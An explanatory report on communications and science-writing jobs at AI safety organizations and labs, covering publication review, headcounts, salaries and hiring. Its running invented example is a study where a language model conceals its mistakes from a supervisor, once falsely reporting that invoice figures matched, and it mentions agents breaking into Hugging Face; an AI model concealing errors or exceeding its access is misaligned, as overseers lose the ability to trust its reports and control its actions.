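# Communications and science-writing jobs in AI safety organizations and AI labs

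## What communications staff do with a research result

AI safety research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of the work consists of experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers might check whether a model will help a user plan a cyberattack, or whether it behaves better when it has signs that someone is testing it. They write up the results in technical papers, which few people outside the field read, so the organizations that do this research also employ staff to explain the results to journalists, officials and the general public. This work is usually called research communications.

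### Who employs them

Research nonprofits study AI models from outside the companies that build them. METR, for example, tests what the most capable models can do. Donors pay for most of this work. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million in grants to nonprofits, universities and individual researchers since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

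Many nonprofits want publicity to draw attention to the risks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, came to think there was plenty of research on how AI can evade human control but too few people to translate it for the public. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, called public awareness the biggest bottleneck in the field in its ad for a *Communications Lead (Research)*, and said it was building a team to "maximize the amount of attention that AI safety receives."

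Safety institutes are taxpayer-funded government bodies that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its ad for a *Transformative AI Engagement Officer*, AISI describes its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI is. Its first audience is therefore officials, and its *Technical Engagement Lead* is responsible for reaching government decision makers in particular. When AISI advertised for a director, it wanted someone who could keep it trusted under "intense public, political and international scrutiny," so publicity that damages that trust is worse for it than no publicity.

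Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are funded by customers and investors, or in DeepMind's case by a parent company. They want publicity to bring them sales, recruits and the goodwill of regulators, and often to help the public understand risks that many of their own staff take seriously. Some of the jobs are explicitly commercial. Anthropic's *Corporate Communications Manager* runs campaigns for investors, the media and business customers with the company's "business objectives" in mind.

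Each of these employers has some institutional messaging, which is what it wants the public to believe about itself and its subject. Staff try to keep this messaging consistent across everything the organization publishes. This creates a problem throughout the occupation, because the person who explains a finding works for an organization with an interest in how people receive it. A nonprofit whose donors worry about AI has such an interest, and so does a company selling a model, though the two interests may conflict. An accurate explanation often serves the employer well, so the explanations need not be false. But Probably Good, a career-advice organization, warns people entering communications that most organizations, including nonprofits, have incentives to mislead in order to win over donors and customers or to manage their reputation.

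According to the job description, OpenAI's *Research Communications Manager, Safety* must make technical work accessible without "oversimplifying, overstating impact, or creating unnecessary alarm," and help "define and reinforce OpenAI's POV" on safety research.

### From draft to headline

In an invented but fairly typical paper, a team at a frontier developer gives one language model 200 simulated office tasks. In 14 of them, or 7%, the model hides a mistake from the person supervising it.

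Researchers write the first draft and do the first round of simplifying. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, by a researcher who has supervised more than 20 papers, recommends cutting a project down to between one and three specific claims, because readers "will rarely take away more than a few sentences." The post distinguishes existence proofs, which assert that something happens at least once, from systematic claims, which assert that it happens generally, across many settings, and need much more evidence. The office experiment supports an existence proof about one model. If the team writes that "language models conceal their errors," it is making a systematic claim that it never tested. This is overclaiming, which means stating a result more strongly or more generally than the evidence allows. Researchers are tempted to overclaim even before communications staff see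 the draft, because stronger claims make more interesting papers. The post's remedies include looking hard for holes in one's own case and printing randomly chosen examples next to the striking ones.

The draft then goes to publication review, where the organization decides whether, when and in what words to release the research. In a small nonprofit, a colleague and the director may simply read the paper, while in a large company the review can involve several departments. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. The former employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that researchers began to avoid projects they expected to have trouble clearing.

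Reports about Google DeepMind are similar. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of Financial Times reporting, reports that the company requires several approvals and holds some papers back for six months. *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025) cites three former researchers who said the company was most reluctant to share work that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini, Google's own model, look bad. These accounts come from current and former staff, most of them unnamed, and do not establish how often review changed or suppressed a finding. Review also has proper uses, such as catching an error or an appendix that would help someone attack a live system. In the office example, a reviewer might ask the team to mention that a newer version of the model hides fewer mistakes. It would be hard for an outsider to tell whether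 the addition was useful context or a way to play down the result.

Next someone has to choose the one sentence that most people will hear. The research communications manager usually does this together with the researchers. Here are three candidates for the office paper:

- "In a simulated office, one model hid its mistakes in 7% of tasks."
- "AI deceives its human supervisors."
- "New test catches AI models that hide their mistakes."

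The first is exact but a little flat. The second omits the setting, the rate and the fact that the team tested only one model. The third is defensible, but it flatters the employer by shifting attention from the model's behavior to the company's test. A manager who rejects the second for overclaiming can still choose the third, which is true, because it suits the company's messaging.

A researcher or staff writer builds a blog post or an explainer around that sentence. An explainer is a plain-language account of a technical result or idea for readers without specialist training. An editor reviews the draft, and designers redraw the researchers' charts. Anthropic's *Standards Editor* edits the company's research posts, maintains its style guide and runs the publication process. Mistakes at this stage tend to be small and unintentional. An editor might cut the words "in simulation" while shortening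 a sentence, or a designer might end the vertical axis at 10%, so that a 7% bar fills most of the chart. Some results never go through this process. A member of OpenAI's alignment team wrote in *Announcing*, the post that introduced the team's blog, that much of its safety research was too short or informal for the company's main blog.

Social media staff or the researchers then write a thread, a series of short posts that summarizes the paper. Much of the audience reads the thread instead of the paper. Adam Gleave, who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time of a machine learning conference, people have usually already seen its big papers on Twitter. The first post in a thread reaches the most people, and it is often shared without the caveats in later posts.

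Researchers also post on their own accounts, outside any launch plan. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and wrote that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Axios' article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took the post for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. It also noted that prominent figures in AI had voiced similar views for years.

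For a large result, a press officer offers the story to journalists in advance. The officer may send a press release, which is an announcement with a headline, a summary and quotations, and may choose journalists to invite to a briefing under embargo. Under an embargo, reporters see the material early and agree to publish nothing before a set time. (Some reports also call DeepMind's six-month hold an embargo, but that hold delays the paper itself.) A press embargo gives reporters time to read the paper and call outside experts, and it gives the organization a burst of coverage on a day it chooses. If the briefing comes only a few hours before the embargo ends, reporters lose most of that time, but the organization still gets the coverage.

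The press officer then prepares the researchers for interviews. The researcher and the reporter need to agree on how the reporter may use what the researcher says. Bye's *AI Journalist* sets out one reporter's terms. On the record, Bye may quote a person by name. On background, Bye may write about what the person said without identifying them. Off the record, Bye will not write about it at all. People often misunderstand these terms, and the Centre for Effective Altruism warns that calling a remark "off the record" does not by itself keep it out of print. *How to Talk to Journalists*, by a working AI reporter, advises safety researchers to settle permissions before they share anything.

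An unprepared researcher may speculate, and the speculation may end up in the headline. Too much control over what researchers say is also harmful, because the public then hears only approved answers. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) reported that DeepMind employees in London were growing frustrated with legally binding limits on what they may say.

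Corrections come last and get the least planning. Press officers ask news outlets to fix errors, editors amend the blog post, and researchers upload a revised paper. Someone has to notice the error first, and large companies hire people to do that. OpenAI, for example, has advertised for a communications manager to track what outsiders are saying and keep colleagues informed. An organization has more reason to correct a mistake that makes it look bad than one that makes it look good. If a newspaper wrongly reports that the office model hid mistakes in 70% of tasks, the developer will quickly ask for a correction. If the newspaper wrongly reports 0.7%, the developer will ask only if someone there feels obliged to.

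### The jobs

The research communications manager is responsible for planning a whole launch. Anthropic's *Communications Manager, Research* handles the story, media strategy and rollout of major papers, and builds the public profiles of research executives. Staff writers and editors are responsible for the text. Anthropic's *Member of Editorial Staff* covers the company and its products as well as its research.

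Press officers pitch stories, answer journalists' questions and prepare people for interviews. OpenAI has a press job devoted to safety, titled *Media Relations, Safety Comms*. Press officers also spend much of their day drafting, and Anthropic lists press releases, talking points, FAQs and briefing documents among the materials for one such job on its product side. Social media and video producers turn the same content into clips, graphics and posts.

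An executive speechwriter may use a research result as one line in a talk about something larger. Anthropic has looked for a writer who could write executive speeches, technical blog posts and campaign messaging. The head of communications supervises all of these staff, decides the organization's messaging and handles crises.

Dex Hunter-Torricke wrote speeches for executives at Google and Facebook and later headed communications at DeepMind. "I only told half the story," Hunter-Torricke told TIME after leaving, meaning the optimistic half. A DeepMind spokesperson, who would not be quoted on the record, disputed this and said the company had always given a balanced account of risks and benefits. Hunter-Torricke was launching a nonprofit and considering a run for parliament at the time, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

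Small organizations combine several of these jobs into one, usually those of manager, writer, editor and press officer. The Center for AI Safety wanted one person to write explainers, keep the style guide, run the fact-checking and help prepare spokespeople for the media. That person would report to the head of public engagement, so the final check on accuracy would sit in a department that existed to win attention and had the most to gain from a striking claim. An early communications post at the UK's AISI also combined blogs, social media, graphics, video, the website and the monitoring of online discussion. Speechwriters are rare outside large companies, and directors of smaller organizations mostly write their own talks.

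Large companies divide the work among more specialized roles, some of them outside communications. OpenAI's *Product Marketing Manager, Research & Safety*, for example, shapes how the company presents its safety research and belongs to a team that works closely with sales.

### Why organizations write their own summaries

Most organizations explain their own papers rather than leaving that to others, despite the conflict of interest. One reason is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in this field. Researchers therefore post their papers online before any outside referee has read them. On the day a result appears, nobody outside the organization has had time to write a careful account of it, unless a reporter got it under embargo.

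Somebody will shorten the paper anyway. A reporter with two hours to cover 60 pages will rely on the abstract, and a stranger on social media may rely on the title. The people who ran the office experiment know that the 7% comes from one model in a simulation, and they can say so in the first sentence of a summary, where others may keep it. Writing a clear summary is also less work than asking a dozen outlets for corrections.

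A polished post on the organization's own site also puts its reputation behind the finding and helps the work reach more people, whether or not the work is good. Whether readers benefit depends on whether the organization holds welcome and unwelcome results to the same standard. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company's bar for claims about how good AI is going to be was "much, much lower" than its bar for discussing the downsides.

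## How many of these jobs exist and what they pay

Nobody has published a census of these jobs, and official employment statistics don't separate them from other public relations and publishing jobs. The usable evidence is a few headcounts that AI companies have given to reporters, one rough count of the AI safety field, and many job ads. It suggests that between 50 and 150 people explain AI safety research as a main part of their job. This estimate is partly guesswork, and the true number could fall outside the range.

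### Communications teams at the developers

Anthropic has disclosed the most about the size of its communications team. In May 2025, Axios' *Anthropic to rapidly expand communications team* put the team at about 20 people and reported that its head, Sasha de Marigny, planned to triple it by the end of the year. By November, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), communications and brand together had about 80 people. Axios called this a tripling within the year, but that would mean the team started the year with about 27 people, more than Axios had reported in May. The two counts may include different roles, but the team grew very fast either way.

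In February 2026, *Tech giants are shelling out up to $400K for AI evangelists* (Angelo, 2026) again put Anthropic's team at 80 people. It credited Business Insider for the story and said the team had tripled over "the past several years." Anthropic had eight openings on the team in November, so 80 is probably the old figure repeated, and the team may well be larger now.

Most of these people do not explain research. The 20 people employed in May 2025 covered policy, corporate, internal, product and research communications, as well as editorial, social media and brand. If Anthropic divided 80 people equally among those eight areas, ten would work on research. The real split is unknown, but the company's job ads are consistent with a small number. Anthropic wanted its research communications manager to be the "primary external comms partner" for the teams that train its models and study their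 inner workings and behavior, which sounds like one person serving several research groups. Anthropic also describes its editorial team as small, and that team covers other subjects besides research.

The latest public count of OpenAI's communications staff is from August 2024. The company had more than 50 then, up from eight when it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* (2024). They worked across the United States, Europe and Asia, and their duties included events, brand design, internal communications and partnerships with well-known people. OpenAI has grown a great deal since then, so its communications team probably has too, even though the top communications post was empty for ten months until November 2026, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (2026).

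Only a partial figure is available for Google DeepMind. Axios' *Communicator Spotlight* (2025) profiled Amanda Carl Pratt, who ran a team of 15 in August 2025. The team handled external communications on policy, responsibility and artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking), as well as executive communications, social media and writing. Her team may not be the whole department. In its ad for a *Senior Manager, Society, Safety & Responsibility Communications*, DeepMind expects the person to work closely with Google's communications teams around the world, so some of the people who publicize DeepMind's research probably work elsewhere in Google.

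These figures add up to about 145 people at three companies, on three different dates. If a tenth to a quarter of them work mainly on research, that is roughly 15 to 35 people. The fractions are a guess based only on the one-in-eight split above.

### Nonprofits and government institutes

A 2025 count of the AI safety field found 49 organizations doing non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, with about 500 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). It also found 67 active organizations doing technical research, with about 600. Neither list shows communications jobs separately. A press officer at a policy group should be among the 500, but an editor at a technical group might not be among the 600, because for some employers the compiler counted only the research teams.

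The compiler looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then chose a number by intuition. Readers soon found one group listed twice. Another reader noticed that each new version raised the figures for past years. If that pattern holds, the current version misses between a third and a half of the people in technical research.

Even so, the count allows a rough estimate. The two lists contain 116 active organizations with an average of nine or ten FTEs each. A group of that size can rarely spare more than one person for communications, and in many groups the director or the researchers do the work. There are about 40 full-time communications people if one organization in three employs one, and about 115 if every organization does. The lower half of this range seems more likely, because most of the organizations do technical research and can leave publicity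 to their researchers.

Several things could make the estimate wrong:

- A few organizations employ whole communications teams, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does, and one person per organization is too low for them.
- Nonprofit communications staff also write fundraising letters and promote events, so some of them spend little time on research.
- If the lists miss half the field, the upper figure doubles to about 230.
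- Government institutes add a few people if the lists leave them out. The UK's AI Security Institute alone has advertised at least three communications or engagement posts.

Counting communications titles on the team pages of 15 or 20 organizations would replace the weakest assumption, the share of groups with a dedicated communications person. The count would need a rule for doubtful titles, because an operations associate may write the newsletter and someone in "engagement" may spend the day meeting officials. It would also need a date, because team pages go out of date. It would still miss some of the work, since team pages usually omit freelance editors and outside press agencies.

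Developers employ 15 to 35 of these people and nonprofits employ 40 to 115, for a total of roughly 50 to 150. Counting everyone in communications at these employers, including those who promote products, brings the total to about 185 to 260. That larger total has probably risen since the companies released their figures.

### What job ads reveal about numbers

Job ads are more recent than the headcounts. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) counted all open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI in early March 2026. They caution that an ad describes a job a company wants to fill, not how many people already do that work. One ad may lead to one hire, ten hires or none, and a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet.

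The number of job openings can be a poor guide to how many jobs exist. Anthropic's communications team had six openings when it employed about 20 people and eight when it employed about 80, so the ads alone would not have shown how much the team had grown.

Some ads don't represent additional jobs. Google DeepMind's safety and responsibility post, for example, covers parental leave. Investors and job boards also republish ads, so some appear several times, and closed ads can stay online for months.

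Denain and Hutcheson found that over the previous year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Their data don't show communications' share of hiring because they don't report it as a separate category. If communications hiring follows the rest of the business, most new communications jobs will be about products and customers. This is an inference, though the best-paid communications ads of early 2026 are consistent with it.

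### What the jobs pay

Ads are much better evidence about pay. California and New York require most employers to include a pay range, and many of these jobs are in San Francisco or New York City. (Britain has no such rule, and DeepMind's London ad gives no figure.)

One remote job at the low end offered $60,000 to $80,000. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, which serves people who want to use their careers to do as much good as possible, listed it in summer 2026 without naming the employer. The title was Senior Communications Associate, but the duties resembled those of a junior job: running social media and newsletters, updating a website and editing event videos.

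At the high end, *Big Tech is shelling out up to $1 million for new hires* (Lake, 2026) reports that OpenAI was offering up to $430,000 plus equity for people to lead its business and infrastructure communications, and that Anthropic was offering $400,000 for a head of product communications. None of these three jobs is mainly about research.

Pay for communications work varies even within one company. OpenAI advertised its safety research communications job at $185,000 to $205,000 plus equity, the same as it offered a communications manager for consumer and lifestyle stories. Pay for a communications manager for monetization started at $297,000, which is $92,000 above the top of that range. OpenAI also offered $275,000 to $330,000 for a media relations job on safety in October 2025, so its safety jobs don't always pay less. Seniority may explain much of the difference, since two people with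 the title "manager" can be at quite different levels.

At Anthropic, the research communications manager, who plans research launches, earns $255,000, while editorial staff start at $295,000. An executive speechwriter gets the same range as the editorial staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Lists Executive Communications Writer Role With Salary Up to $345,000* (2026). Anthropic has also sought a communications lead for the Anthropic Institute, a job that includes building the public profile of the company's co-founder Jack Clark.

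| Job | Employer | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Communications Associate (remote) | Unnamed, listed by Effective Altruism | $60,000–$80,000 |
| Communications Lead (Research) | Center for AI Safety | $110,000–$180,000 |
| Research Communications Manager, Safety | OpenAI | $185,000–$205,000 plus equity |
| Communications Manager, Research | Anthropic | $255,000 |
| Communications Lead, The Anthropic Institute | Anthropic | $255,000–$320,000 |
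| Standards Editor | Anthropic | $265,000–$295,000 |
| Media Relations, Safety Comms | OpenAI | $275,000–$330,000 plus equity |
| Member of Editorial Staff | Anthropic | $295,000–$345,000 |
| Executive Communications Writer | Anthropic, reported by EconoTimes | $295,000–$345,000 |

Advertised pay can differ from what people earn. Anthropic's own page lists a single figure of $255,000 for its research manager, but another copy of the ad gives a range of $185,000 to $255,000, so Anthropic may have changed the offer. Equity is harder to compare. OpenAI's ads don't give its value. Anthropic's ads list only salary, though the company offers to match employees' donations of equity, which implies that at least some of them receive it. Nonprofits have no shares to give, so the gap in total pay between nonprofits and developers is wider than the gap in salaries.

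That gap is already large. The Center for AI Safety's maximum pay is $5,000 below OpenAI's minimum for similar work in the same city. The maximum for the remote post is less than a third of the Anthropic research manager's salary.

Compared with the wider job market, though, only the developers' pay looks unusual. The average US communications director earns about $107,000 according to the jobs site Indeed (cited by Angelo), or $110,000 according to ZipRecruiter (cited by Lake). The Center for AI Safety's range starts at about that level. San Francisco is expensive, so the bottom of that range is less generous than it looks, but a press officer from a university or charity could plausibly get a raise by moving to an AI safety nonprofit.

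### Demand and competition for staff

The developers' spending clearly shows their demand for communicators, and much of that demand is for a better reputation. Angelo links the hiring to public unease about AI. In a Pew Research Center poll, 50% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the technology, up from 37% in 2021. The communications consultants whom Lake quotes say that clear explanation has become a business asset, but they have an interest in saying so. Google DeepMind wants its safety and responsibility manager to produce narratives that "drive trust in Google DeepMind amongst key opinion formers." Either a good explainer of research or someone who is mainly good at persuasion could do that job.

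Evidence of demand at nonprofits is weaker and comes from a very small sample. On one day in summer 2026, Effective Altruism's job board listed nine openings, two of them in communications.

In an online argument about whether METR had drawn too many experienced people away from other safety work, an outside commenter wrote that one more person with general, entrepreneurial or communications skills would be worth a lot more than one more technical researcher. A METR staff member would say only that technical talent was not vastly more important. Neither offered data, and the commenter had grouped communicators with founders and generalists, so the exchange is weak evidence about communications jobs.

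Judging from the salaries alone, the pay gap may make hiring harder for nonprofits. A writer with ten years' experience could double their salary by choosing Anthropic over the Center for AI Safety. Nonprofits might then end up with younger staff, or train people who soon leave for a developer. The public might also hear more from companies that sell AI products.

The closest evidence is about researchers. In the same argument about METR, participants who disagreed on much else agreed that Anthropic employed many experienced safety researchers, many of whom had come from other safety jobs. Communicators may behave differently. They can find work in any industry, so a nonprofit competes for them with hospitals and newspapers as well as AI companies. Some people who are most worried about AI would refuse to promote a company that builds it, and others would accept lower pay to be free to criticize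 the developers in public.

Settling the question would require data on how long nonprofit vacancies stay open, how many candidates turn down offers and where departing staff go, which employers rarely publish. The Center for AI Safety's ad for a communications lead is now closed, which could mean that it filled the job or stopped looking.

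## What employers ask for and how people are hired

All of these employers want someone who can understand a technical paper and explain it to people who can't. They differ on how much experience that takes and on who should check the result. The comparison below covers six ads. Four are for jobs already described: OpenAI's safety research communications manager, Anthropic's research communications manager and editorial staff, and the Center for AI Safety's communications lead. The fifth, *Senior Communications Manager*, is for the second in command of communications at the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The sixth, from January 2025, is for a fairly junior job running AISI's website and social media.

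| Job | Experience | Technical knowledge | Writing samples | Press contacts | Accuracy duties | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research communications (safety) | 7+ years | Strong understanding of AI or a related field | Not mentioned | Builds and maintains them | Keeps launches "grounded in evidence" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, research communications | 8+ years | Familiarity with AI safety a plus | Not mentioned | Builds and maintains them | None listed | Not stated |
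| Anthropic, editorial staff | No number | Enough to spot "what's overclaimed" | Published or edited work | None | Upholds standards for everything published | Not stated |
| Center for AI Safety | No number | Can grasp complex research quickly | Not mentioned | Helps prepare spokespeople | Runs fact-checking and final quality control | Head of Public Engagement |
| FAR.AI | 5+ years | Familiarity with AI a plus | Task test | Builds a press list | Secures accurate coverage | Head of Communications and Brand |
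| AISI | Some | Some understanding of its research a plus | Writing task | None | Keeps the website accurate | Not stated |

The two developers ask for the most experience in jobs that deal with journalists. For its editing job, Anthropic asks for published work instead of a set number of years of experience. None of the six ads requires a computer science degree. Contacts can matter more than a degree. For example, Google DeepMind prefers a senior safety communications manager who already knows policy and technology reporters in London or Washington.

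A job ad describes what the employer wants, and the person hired may not match it. The exact wording may not mean much either, since Anthropic uses its own model to help write job descriptions, according to *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025). Both nonprofits have now filled their jobs, and the Center for AI Safety says so on its page for the *Communications Lead (Research Translation)*.

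### Accuracy and the message

OpenAI's safety communications manager must keep launches grounded in evidence and "appropriately scoped," and also in line with the company's safety, policy and communications priorities. A launch can usually meet both demands. They conflict when a result is solid but unwelcome, and OpenAI doesn't say which should come first.

The same manager must avoid "creating unnecessary alarm," but the ad includes no warning against unnecessary reassurance. The closest it comes is a duty to communicate responsibly about limitations and uncertainty. Someone who followed the list literally would have more reason to soften a frightening sentence than to toughen a comforting one. The Center for AI Safety asks for accurate claims and as much attention as possible, but its ad includes no warning against alarm.

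Anthropic wants its editor to know "the current AI landscape" well enough to spot "what's overclaimed." That mostly means other people's claims, so the requirement is less of a safeguard for Anthropic's own writing than it first appears. The editor is also expected to "hold the line" on everything Anthropic publishes, but the example given is about voice, with colleagues coming to the editor when a text needs to "sound like us." An editor who can spot exaggeration elsewhere can probably spot it at Anthropic too, so the job may still protect accuracy in practice. The research communications manager's five listed duties don't include checking facts, which is presumably left to the researchers and the standards editor.

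Google DeepMind's *Society, Safety & Responsibility* writer joins a team dedicated to "cementing trust and confidence" in the company as the leader in bringing about artificial general intelligence safely. The team is therefore committed to a conclusion about DeepMind before it sees new test results. The writer must also avoid oversimplifying the challenges, which is in tension with that goal. The *Science & Frontier AI Research* writer has a similar pair of duties, which are to keep technical claims accurate at launches and to keep all written material in line with the company's scientific narrative.

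The jobs with the clearest duty to be accurate are mostly outside the publicity department. OpenAI's *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* edits system cards, the reports in which a developer explains how it tested a new model and what risks remain. The editor decides which caveats to highlight and where a claim needs more evidence, and works in the department that runs the safety tests, although OpenAI's careers page lists the job under marketing. Marketing Brew described the ad as part of a wider trend of AI companies hiring people to explain their safety work after a series of incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI probably created the job partly to protect its reputation.

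Nonprofits have similar jobs. At GovAI, a London-based institute that studies AI governance, the *(Senior) Research Editor* works alongside the director of policy and research and checks reports for gaps in reasoning. Epoch AI's *Lead Editor* reports to the head of operations. Epoch AI ranked that job's duties, putting editing research first and dealing with the media fourth.

At the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, by contrast, the person hired reports to someone in charge of publicity. FAR.AI's target is one to three good media placements per quarter "with accurate framing." That is better than counting headlines, although FAR.AI's own staff will decide which coverage was accurate. None of the six ads mentions the power to delay or stop a release, though the Center for AI Safety's ad comes closest with "final quality control."

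### The skills, task by task

The invented office paper, in which one language model hid a mistake in 14 of 200 simulated tasks, shows what these jobs require day to day.

The first task is to read the paper for its limits. Google DeepMind tells applicants for both writing jobs that they needn't be engineers but must be able to understand research papers. One limit here is the sample size. With only 200 tasks, chance alone means that the true rate for tasks like these could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. A good reader would also ask how many mistakes the model made in total, since a reporter may ask the same question. The figure would be 7% whether the model made 150 mistakes and hid fewer than a tenth of them or made 28 and hid half.

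Suppose the answer is 28. The writer now needs the same result at several lengths, since Epoch AI's lead editor, for example, turns papers into blog posts, newsletters and tweets:

- **Headline:** "AI model hid some mistakes in office simulation"
- **Social media post:** "We gave an AI model 200 simulated office tasks. It made 28 mistakes and hid 14 of them from its supervisor. We tested only one model, and we don't know how often this happens in real offices."
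- **Opening of an explainer:** "Companies are starting to let AI models do office work with little supervision, so it matters whether the models own up to their mistakes. We tested one model on 200 simulated tasks. It made 28 mistakes and reported half of them. In the other 14 cases, it handed in the work as if nothing had gone wrong. Once, it entered the wrong total on an invoice, noticed the error, and told its supervisor that the figures matched."

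The headline has only eight words, including "some" and "simulation." A writer in a hurry would cut those two first, which would make the headline wrong.

Editing a specialist takes some tact. The researcher's draft might read, "The model exhibited concealment in 7% of rollouts under the oversight condition." An editor might change this to "The model lied to its boss in 7% of tasks," which is much clearer. But "lied" implies that the model knew about each mistake and meant to mislead, and the team may be able to show that only for the invoice. The researcher objects, the editor asks what the model did, and they settle on "left the mistake out of its report." Anthropic wants its editors to edit this way while keeping the expert's voice. GovAI also wants its editor to comment on the substance, here perhaps asking whether the paper's conclusion follows from results from a single model.

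Next, a press officer has to prepare the researcher for a hostile question, such as "Why is your company selling a product that deceives people?" An unprepared researcher might answer that it was only 7%, which sounds dismissive, or start guessing about real customers. A better answer is "It did hide mistakes, in 14 of our 200 test tasks. We haven't measured how often that happens when customers use it." Here the researcher concedes what is true and admits what the team doesn't know. OpenAI's manager writes questions and answers like these in advance for sensitive research. Bad preparation can teach researchers to dodge, for example by answering every question with a line about how seriously the company takes safety.

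The hardest task is refusing a false simplification. If the developer's next model hides no mistakes on the same 200 tasks, an executive may want to announce that it "no longer hides its mistakes." But a model that hid mistakes in 1% of tasks would still have about a 13% chance of hiding none in 200, so the result isn't enough to justify the claim. The communicator has to say no to someone senior, and preferably offer a replacement such as "The new model hid no mistakes in the same 200 tasks." Even that sentence needs a caveat if engineers used those tasks to train the new model.

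Probably Good advises being open in such moments about an organization's failures as well as its successes, "even if this comes at a cost." The ads give little idea of who would bear the consequences, which a new employee has good reason to ask about.

### How AI tools change the work

In May 2025, Anthropic's head of communications, Sasha de Marigny, told Axios that the company's model, Claude, was "a prominent team member for everyone," but that communications people had to be "BS detectors." De Marigny wanted experts who could spot an oversimplified explanation or supply context the model lacked. De Marigny also thought people were still much better at critical thinking.

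By 2026, some employers expected much heavier use of AI tools. OpenAI wants its safety transparency editor to be "deeply AI-native" and to use them to speed up drafting, combine source material, find precedents and prepare documents for reviewers. The editor should also build systems that make the next ten explanations easier to produce. OpenAI still expects the editor to judge which details matter and which caveats to highlight, and to earn the trust of the technical experts. Google DeepMind lists fluency with AI tools only as "a plus" for its two writers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell these tools, so they have a commercial reason to present their staff as enthusiastic users.

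The most extreme example comes from technical writing, a neighboring job. In *Orchestrating docs instead of writing them yourself*, a 2026 podcast from the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, Sarah Deaton of Anthropic describes how the company produces its product documentation. People now type almost none of the text. They direct Claude, review what it writes and record their objections to improve its instructions. The most valuable instructions require someone to decide who a document is for and why it exists. Without them, both models and human writers tend to describe a feature instead of helping the reader do something.

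Research communications may not follow the same path. A technical writer can check instructions by running the software, but there is no equally quick way to check whether a summary of a paper has kept the right caveats. OpenAI also expects its editor to learn about unfamiliar research partly through AI tools. If the editor uses a model to explain the paper, draft the summary and check the draft, the same misreading could survive all three steps, so the editor still has to be able to read the paper.

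AI tools may also take over the routine work that beginners learn from. This has begun at Epoch AI, though it still advertised a junior job, *Communications Specialist*, in August 2026. The specialist monitors a list of media contacts that is already "largely automated." The job also includes checking links, scheduling posts and writing first drafts of event descriptions and speaker biographies.

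### Ways in

Journalism is one of the most direct routes. Epoch AI's *Writer & Editor* needs at least five years as an editor at a major publication but isn't expected to know about AI, because "interest in learning matters more than expertise." For its lead editor in 2025, however, Epoch AI looked for someone "deeply embedded" in debates about AI. It had renamed that job from "Communications Lead" to emphasize AI knowledge and hands-on editing. The requirements probably differ because the writer and editor will produce journalism for the general public, while the lead editor spends much of the time on researchers' drafts.

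OpenAI also accepts applicants with backgrounds in journalism, intelligence, government or research for its *Strategic Narrative and Impact Lead, Intelligence and Investigations*, who explains the company's work against misuse of its models. Applicants must be able to tell credible evidence from an interesting anecdote.

People from press offices and corporate communications are best placed to get the managers' jobs at the developers. Others find these jobs hard to enter, because few journalists or academics have spent seven or eight years planning launches. Speechwriting is a narrower route. Google DeepMind's *Communications Lead, Post AGI Research, DeepMind* (2026) requires seven years of speechwriting and work with senior executives, plus two years of writing about technology.

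Researchers have an advantage in editing jobs close to the research. GovAI values professional editing experience but doesn't require it, and it offers people with strong research backgrounds a say in what the institute studies. In an older ad, *Technical Communications Specialist (Expression of Interest)*, FAR.AI preferred applicants who had studied or worked in computer science or another quantitative field. It promised to credit hires as co-authors or in the acknowledgments to help them build a portfolio. Anthropic has also looked for specialists from other sciences. De Marigny invited biologists who love to communicate to get in touch, hoping to explain biology in a way "that actual biologists will listen to."

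There are fewer openings for beginners. Epoch AI requires only two years of professional experience for its communications specialist, and AISI asked for previous communications experience without giving a number. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours finds "no single clear career pipeline and few obvious entry points" in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, its 2026 review of jobs that help the field grow. It counts communications among these jobs and points writers to the Tarbell Fellowship, which teaches the basics of AI journalism and pays fellows a stipend while they work in newsrooms.

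The career guides differ somewhat on where to start. Probably Good suggests developing expertise in a subject, perhaps through a degree, while learning to communicate. In *Communicating ideas*, 80,000 Hours recommends starting with a team that is outstanding at communications, even at a startup or agency whose work does little good. The better starting point depends on the job. Building subject knowledge first would suit someone who hopes to edit papers at GovAI, while a few years at a good agency would be better preparation for managing launches at Anthropic.

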